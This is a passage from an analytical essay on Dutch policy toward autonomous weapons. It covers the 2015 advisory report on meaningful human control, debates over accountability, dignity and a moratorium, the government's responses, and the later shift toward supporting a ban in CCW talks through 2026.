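A commander may also be reckless, which under Dutch law means knowingly accepting a substantial risk that a war crime will result. The committee's examples were using a weapon in a type of situation it was not designed for and leaving it to poorly trained operators. It added that commanders cannot use the weapon's complexity or the time between launch and attack as an excuse, because both are reasons for greater restraint. At one point the committee also included commanders who "should have known" of the risk. That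 is closer to negligence, because a commander who never thought about the danger has not knowingly accepted it.

Finally, an autonomous weapon may cause a violation of the law that nobody could foresee, for example after a technical failure. The committee saw no fundamental difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons in this case. If the commander knew of a significant risk of failure, the launch may have been reckless. Otherwise there may be nobody to punish. The state may still be liable, but the committee acknowledged that individual victims often find it difficult to take a state to court.

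In the example, a commander who had read reports of radars beside hospitals would probably be guilty of recklessness, but one who had good reason to believe the radars would stay in the hills would probably not be guilty of anything.

The committee did not think that *command responsibility* could fill such gaps. This doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A machine is not a subordinate, and nobody can punish it. The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate misuses the weapon, though a commander may struggle to supervise an operator who understands the weapon much better.

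The committee acknowledged one possible gap, which concerns recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge", meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Most scholars think this excludes recklessness, and the committee wrote that if they are right, "there would be an accountability gap". It added that the court could still interpret the article differently, and that every national legal system has some form of recklessness.

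National courts are of little use if the commander's own government does not want a trial, and the international court exists largely for such cases. The committee did not mention this gap in its concluding chapter, writing instead that there was no gap as long as humans decide on deployment. The ministers repeated that unqualified claim to parliament in 2016. When D66 asked about war crimes that result from technical faults or programming errors, the ministers promised thorough testing but did not say who would be liable.

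Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had reached the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (April 2015), and they summarised their case in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). They argued that a machine has no criminal intent and cannot be punished. In their view, its commander is not directly liable, because the machine acted independently, and usually escapes command responsibility too, because nobody could prevent or punish what the machine did.

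The committee, Human Rights Watch and IHRC agree that command responsibility does not fit a machine, but they disagree about whether the launch is the act that matters for responsibility. The committee has the better argument on reckless launches, since a person can be guilty of releasing something dangerous. Human Rights Watch and IHRC have a stronger case when everyone was careful and the weapon still selected the wrong target. A court could examine what a soldier who picked that target saw and thought, but with an autonomous weapon it can examine only what the commander expected.

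Responsibility can also be hard to prove. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders, programmers and manufacturers can each say that they made only a small part of the decision. The committee suggested that autonomous weapons could record data for investigators. This would help to show who decided what, but an honest mistake would still not be a crime.

### Human dignity

Christof Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill and when might be inherently wrong, even if they obeyed the law and killed fewer people than soldiers do. He thought the law is based on the assumption that a human makes this decision. PAX argued that handing it to a machine amounts to outsourcing morality and harms the dignity of the people under attack, of the soldiers and of the public in whose name they fight.

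The committee contrasted this with the views of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin expects that engineers will be able to equip weapons with an "ethical governor" that would block any attack that breaks the law. He thinks robots could eventually behave better than soldiers because they need not shoot in self-defence, may have better sensors than humans and feel no anger or desire for revenge. Human Rights Watch replied that robots would also lack compassion.

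Arkin's argument matters a great deal if the question is how many civilians die. But it does not resolve Heyns's concern, because he had already supposed that machines might kill fewer people and still thought it might be wrong to let them decide.

The committee argued that meaningful human control removes the problem because a human weighs the decision to deploy the weapon and intends the lethal force, even if the weapon picks the target. In its chapter on ethics, the committee concluded that ethical issues would then cause no "serious problems", and in its final chapter that they would cause no problems at all. The ministers were more careful in 2016, writing that "not problematic" does not mean "always good".

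By then Heyns had moved somewhat closer to the committee's position. In April 2015 he said it might be useful to regard human control as being exercised by a person who weighs military necessity and proportionality in advance, for a limited area and time. The committee could also point out that soldiers have long killed from a distance. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it, so if dignity required someone to consider each victim, much ordinary warfare would violate it too.

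PAX could reply that the gunner at least chose the trench. The disagreement about dignity therefore largely repeats the one about the two loops, and the committee's answer will persuade only readers who already accept that a human decision to launch can be enough. This is easiest to accept for the anti-radar weapon, which searches for equipment, although people may be operating that equipment. A weapon that searches for human beings is much closer to what Heyns and PAX feared, but the three components of meaningful control do not distinguish between the two weapons.

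## Existing law, the rejected moratorium and the eleven recommendations

The committee accepted weapons that humans cannot recall after launch, provided that humans control the wider targeting process. It concluded that states did not need new law to secure that control.

### Why autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV gave three grounds on which humanitarian law bans a weapon outright:

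- Nobody can direct it at military targets only. Bacteriological weapons, for example, inevitably spread to civilians.
- It causes unnecessary suffering or excessive injury, as lasers that blind people permanently do.
- Nobody can keep its effects within legal limits. The committee's example was a computer virus that attacks a military network but also disables the emergency services.

A particular autonomous weapon may well be illegal on one of these grounds. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), by the D66 MP Salima Belhaj, mentions one that carries a blinding laser. But autonomous weapons share only the ability to select and attack targets by themselves, and some can tell a military target from a civilian object in the right surroundings. The committee therefore wanted Article 36 reviewers to judge each weapon separately.

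This part of the argument is hard to fault, because a Harpy searching for radars far from any civilians does not fit any of the three grounds. But the argument shows only that the law does not ban every autonomous weapon. It does not settle whether the law has enough rules for those it allows.

Opponents can also appeal to the Martens Clause, which invokes humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in situations that no treaty covers. The committee replied that no customary rule forbids computerised weapons from killing, and that there is no agreement on how to interpret the clause or measure public conscience. But it acknowledged that negotiators had referred to the clause when they banned poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Belhaj cites an Ipsos poll from February 2021, which found that 59.2% of Dutch people opposed using fully autonomous weapons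 in war. The poll has no legal force, but it could help persuade governments to make new law.

The committee regarded meaningful human control as a standard that already follows from existing law and from practices such as NATO's targeting process. Because a weapon cannot make the legal judgments an attack requires, commanders may launch an attack only if they have the information and training to make those judgments themselves. The committee therefore saw no need for a new norm, although it thought states could explain the existing one in an interpretative guide.

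The argument depends on weapons being unable to make these judgments. The committee wrote that, legally, it makes no difference whether a human or a weapon selects the target, as long as the attack follows the rules. If a weapon could one day follow them unaided, the argument would no longer be a reason to require a human. Belhaj likewise noted that no legal rule requires that it always be a person who weighs civilian harm against military advantage. She also quotes the Red Cross's answer that the law places its duties on people, not weapons. That reading is plausible, but states have never agreed on how much human control it requires, which is a good reason to put the requirement in writing.

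The committee was much stricter about policing. Human rights law governs law enforcement even during a war, such as when an army keeps order in occupied territory, and it permits lethal force only in narrowly defined situations. Police usually have alternatives, such as arrest. The committee concluded that using autonomous weapons to kill individuals outside combat would almost always be illegal, and that any unavoidable lethal force should remain under human control. It did not say whether control in the wider loop would be enough for policing. That seems unlikely, since nobody can know in advance whether a particular suspect will surrender.

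### Was a moratorium expedient?

The committee considered Heyns's proposed moratorium together with the permanent ban that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted.

The committee argued that a moratorium was not expedient because autonomous weapons would remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years. People could therefore ensure that each use was lawful, and somebody would be accountable if it was not. For this reason, the committee considered the technology neither illegal nor unethical in itself. It also wanted research to continue, partly because governments have to understand a technology before they can regulate it.

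PAX also complained that the committee had considered how much autonomy the Netherlands wanted, but not what would happen if many countries had autonomous weapons or used them against the Dutch. A commander's duty to use a weapon lawfully does not prevent an arms race. In 2016 the Socialist Party asked whether states would resort to force more readily if their own soldiers were out of danger. The ministers did not address this question, answering only that new weapons have always appeared and that what matters is whether the law permits them.

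PAX also thought the committee trusted weapon reviews too much, because only a few states carried them out, the reviews were not transparent, and cluster munitions had passed review before states banned them. The ministers largely conceded these points in their written answers of May 2016, which the Tweede Kamer published. They confirmed that now-banned types of landmine and cluster bomb had passed national reviews. They also did not know exactly which countries held reviews, although 174 states had a treaty obligation to hold them.

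The ministers explained that reviewers ask whether armed forces *can* use a weapon lawfully. States later banned these weapons mainly because some countries had often used them unlawfully. This is a reasonable defence of the reviewers, but it strengthens PAX's case for a treaty, because a weapon can pass review and still do so much harm in practice that states decide to ban it.

According to PAX, people claim in almost every arms control debate that existing law is sufficient. States have still adopted treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers, and biological and chemical weapons. When the Socialist Party raised some of these bans, the ministers replied that states had adopted them because of the weapons' effects, not because humans lacked control. That distinction is correct, but it does not show that general rules are enough. Belhaj said that landmines and cluster munitions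 had arguably always violated the rule of distinction, yet armed forces used them for decades until treaties banned them by name.

Blinding lasers are the closest precedent, because states banned them in 1995, before they came into general use. PAX wanted the same precaution for autonomous weapons and thought that anyone in doubt should hold back.

### Was it feasible?

The committee's first practical objection concerned dual-use technology. Software for driverless cars can also help to guide weapons, so it is difficult to separate permitted from prohibited technology. GroenLinks asked whether this was equally true of chemical weapons. The ministers thought chemical weapons were easier to control because they require physical materials and involve only a few industries, whereas carmakers, hospitals and banks all use intelligent software.

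This is a good argument against restricting the software, but a treaty does not have to restrict it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons and allows the same substances for industrial use. States could similarly ban a type of weapon, or a way of using it, without restricting the underlying technology.

The committee also asked, "a moratorium on what?", because states had not agreed on definitions. This lack of agreement was an obstacle to an immediate pause, but less of an obstacle to negotiations, in which states could settle the definitions. The committee had written its own definition and was urging states to agree on one quickly.

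The report's best argument against a moratorium was that compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium or uranium, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update might turn one into the other. Inspectors would need intrusive access to military and civilian companies, and governments would still not trust each other.

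But states have accepted bans that they could not verify well. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the committee noted that there had been no documented use of biological weapons since the ban. However, the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention. An unverified ban may therefore discourage use more effectively than development.

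Finally, the committee pointed out that only five of the states at the CCW meeting of April 2015 had supported a moratorium or ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The convention had 121 parties. A treaty was clearly out of reach that year. But the Dutch government was among those that had not supported a moratorium or ban, so the lack of support was a weak reason to advise it against supporting one.

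Support for restrictions also grew. By the ministers' count, twelve countries wanted additional restrictions in April 2016. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) put the number in favour of a ban on fully autonomous weapons at about thirty.

### The recommendations and the government's answers

The committee made eleven recommendations, and the Dutch government answered all of them on 4 March 2016. The government adopted the committee's definition of an autonomous weapon and its concept of meaningful human control, and agreed that the concept required no new rules. The table groups the recommendations by subject and keeps their original numbers.

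| Subject | Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use and procurement | 1. Give autonomous weapons a role in the Dutch armed forces, always under meaningful human control. | Agreed. The forces must also be able to defend themselves against such weapons. |
| | 2. Distinguish autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones. | Agreed emphatically, and rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance. |
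| Reviews and testing | 5. Argue in the CCW for more national Article 36 reviews, more openness about the results and more exchange of information. | It had promoted reviews in 2014 and 2015 and would continue. |
| | 6. Review autonomous weapons strictly before buying them, with meaningful human control as a benchmark and a key role for the Dutch review committee. | Agreed, and promised to state explicitly that the committee had reviewed any weapon with autonomous functions that it acquired. |
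| | 8. Test the weapons extensively in realistic conditions. | Existing policy. |
| Design and ethics training | 7. Ensure that designers apply "morally responsible engineering", which includes deciding who is responsible for what. | Existing policy, supported by research into how people and machines work together. |
| | 9. Cover autonomous weapons in military ethics training, especially for commanders. | Soldiers already studied the ethics of using weapons. Courses would cover questions that the rules of engagement left open. |
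| Diplomacy | 3. Stay active in the CCW, encourage public debate and keep in close contact with NGOs and scientists. | Agreed, and pointed to research it was funding. |
| | 4. Seek rapid agreement on definitions, with control understood as covering the wider loop, and coordinate within NATO. | Agreed that definitions were necessary. In November 2015 it had proposed a formal group of government experts, but too few states supported this. |
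| | 10. Work for an interpretative guide to existing law, possibly with examples of best practice. | Promised to propose one in April 2016. |
| A fresh look | 11. Review the advice after five years. | Agreed. |

Little in this list required a change of policy, and the cabinet said the advice supported and supplemented its existing policy. The clearest new commitment was its answer to recommendation 6. In May the ministers specified that the statement would appear in their letters to parliament about purchases. Recommendation 1 had no immediate effect, because the Netherlands had no autonomous weapons as the committee defined them and did not plan to buy any.

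The committee had written that nobody should use weapons without meaningful human control. The cabinet went further and also rejected the development of such fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could never comply with international law, but it declined a moratorium on them.

This position is awkward because if such weapons are always illegal and no state has a good reason to want them, the Dutch armed forces would lose nothing from a ban. The cabinet relied on the committee's practical objections and added that restrictions would probably be ineffective and harm civilian technology. It also claimed that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered a moratorium unfeasible. The Dutch Red Cross objected, and in May the ministers acknowledged that the ICRC had neither called for a moratorium nor said whether one was feasible.

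### From no new rules to a ban

Dutch diplomats took the committee's approach to Geneva, where in April 2016 they proposed the interpretative guide and supported a group of government experts that would discuss autonomous weapons but not negotiate restrictions. The ministers feared that talks about restrictions would damage the dialogue about human control. The group first met in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles.

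Parliament became less patient, and in April 2019 eight parties called on the government to work for the broadest possible binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction. According to Belhaj, the cabinet replied that September that it did not favour new rules designed only for possible future weapons. Its position on autonomous weapons still rested largely on the 2015 report.

The government requested the promised reassessment in 2020. The Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* cites rapid advances in robotics and AI and new insights from the international talks.

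Belhaj published her paper before the update was ready. She thought the government had embraced meaningful human control without giving it concrete content, and made six proposals:

1. An international treaty should guarantee meaningful human control and ban fully autonomous weapons.
2. The government should press other countries to put Article 36 into national law.
3. It should specify which steps in targeting a human must perform.
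4. It should not fund fully autonomous weapons, and should try to stop the EU and NATO from doing so.
5. Every autonomous weapon that the Netherlands develops or buys should record data for later investigation.
6. Ministers should discuss the risks of autonomous weapons with parliament before and after each mission.

Belhaj wanted an international treaty because national rules would make Dutch companies lose orders and jobs while foreign competitors benefited. If countries could not agree on one through the CCW within a year, she wanted the Netherlands to start another process with like-minded states.

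The government replied on 28 June 2021 that it still considered existing law sufficient for the time being. It placed itself, with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, in a large middle group that wanted guidance on existing law. But it promised to reconsider once it had the new advice.

That advice came in December 2021, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, for example in a new CCW protocol, and called this the most important difference from 2015. They also wanted international rules for the development, purchase and use of semi-autonomous weapons. They cited the growth in investment and military use, and the risk of abuse by states and armed groups.

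Because of the same developments, the report recommended that the Netherlands invest in semi-autonomous weapons together with its allies. It also asked the government to insist on AI whose workings people can explain, and suggested that states consider strict liability, under which a state would pay for damage even if it had taken every precaution.

In their *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) accepted the advice on a ban "in full". They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify existing law but were not yet ready for a ban or new obligations. The country would now support international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons and to specify the rules for using other autonomous weapons, possibly in a CCW protocol.

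The advisers therefore changed their position mainly on the need for a treaty. In 2015 they had thought a guide explaining existing law was enough, but in 2021 they wanted states to write that law's consequences into binding rules. They still maintained that such rules would make existing law more specific, and that the law already prohibited the use of fully autonomous weapons. The cabinet had said much the same about those weapons in 2016, while opposing a moratorium on them.

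"Fully autonomous" no longer meant only a weapon that would run the whole targeting process, so a ban based on the newer definition might cover weapons that the 2015 report would have allowed. Hoekstra and Ollongren wanted a definition that excluded the Goalkeeper and the Patriot but was not so narrow that the ban had no practical effect. Those two examples do little to show where the boundary should lie, because operators supervise both weapons.

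The ministers also attached conditions to their support. They considered it important that every state actively developing autonomous weapons join the ban. Taken strictly, this condition would let any major military power prevent a ban by staying out. They wanted Dutch researchers to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. They rejected compulsory publication of all weapon reviews, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They declined to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control because the control required against an incoming missile at sea differs from that required in a crowded city.

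At a CAVV symposium in January 2023, speakers cited the advice on autonomous weapons as an example of the committee changing the government's position. That description fits the 2021 report, but the 2015 report had mostly confirmed what the government already thought.

### The talks in Geneva up to November 2026

The government chose to keep working through the CCW, where the major military powers take part, although some states and NGOs wanted to move the talks elsewhere. In 2024 a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, began chairing the expert group. This gave the Netherlands a prominent role, but a chair has to seek consensus and cannot simply promote one country's policy.

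In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, under a mandate that ran until the CCW's review conference in 2026. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft the text.

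The 2015 objection that too few states would support such a process no longer holds, although states have agreed to write rules, not to ban the weapons. The Netherlands now has a drafting process in the forum it preferred, but not yet the protocol it said in 2022 it would support. According to The Science Diplomat, governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either country could block a protocol because the CCW decides by consensus.
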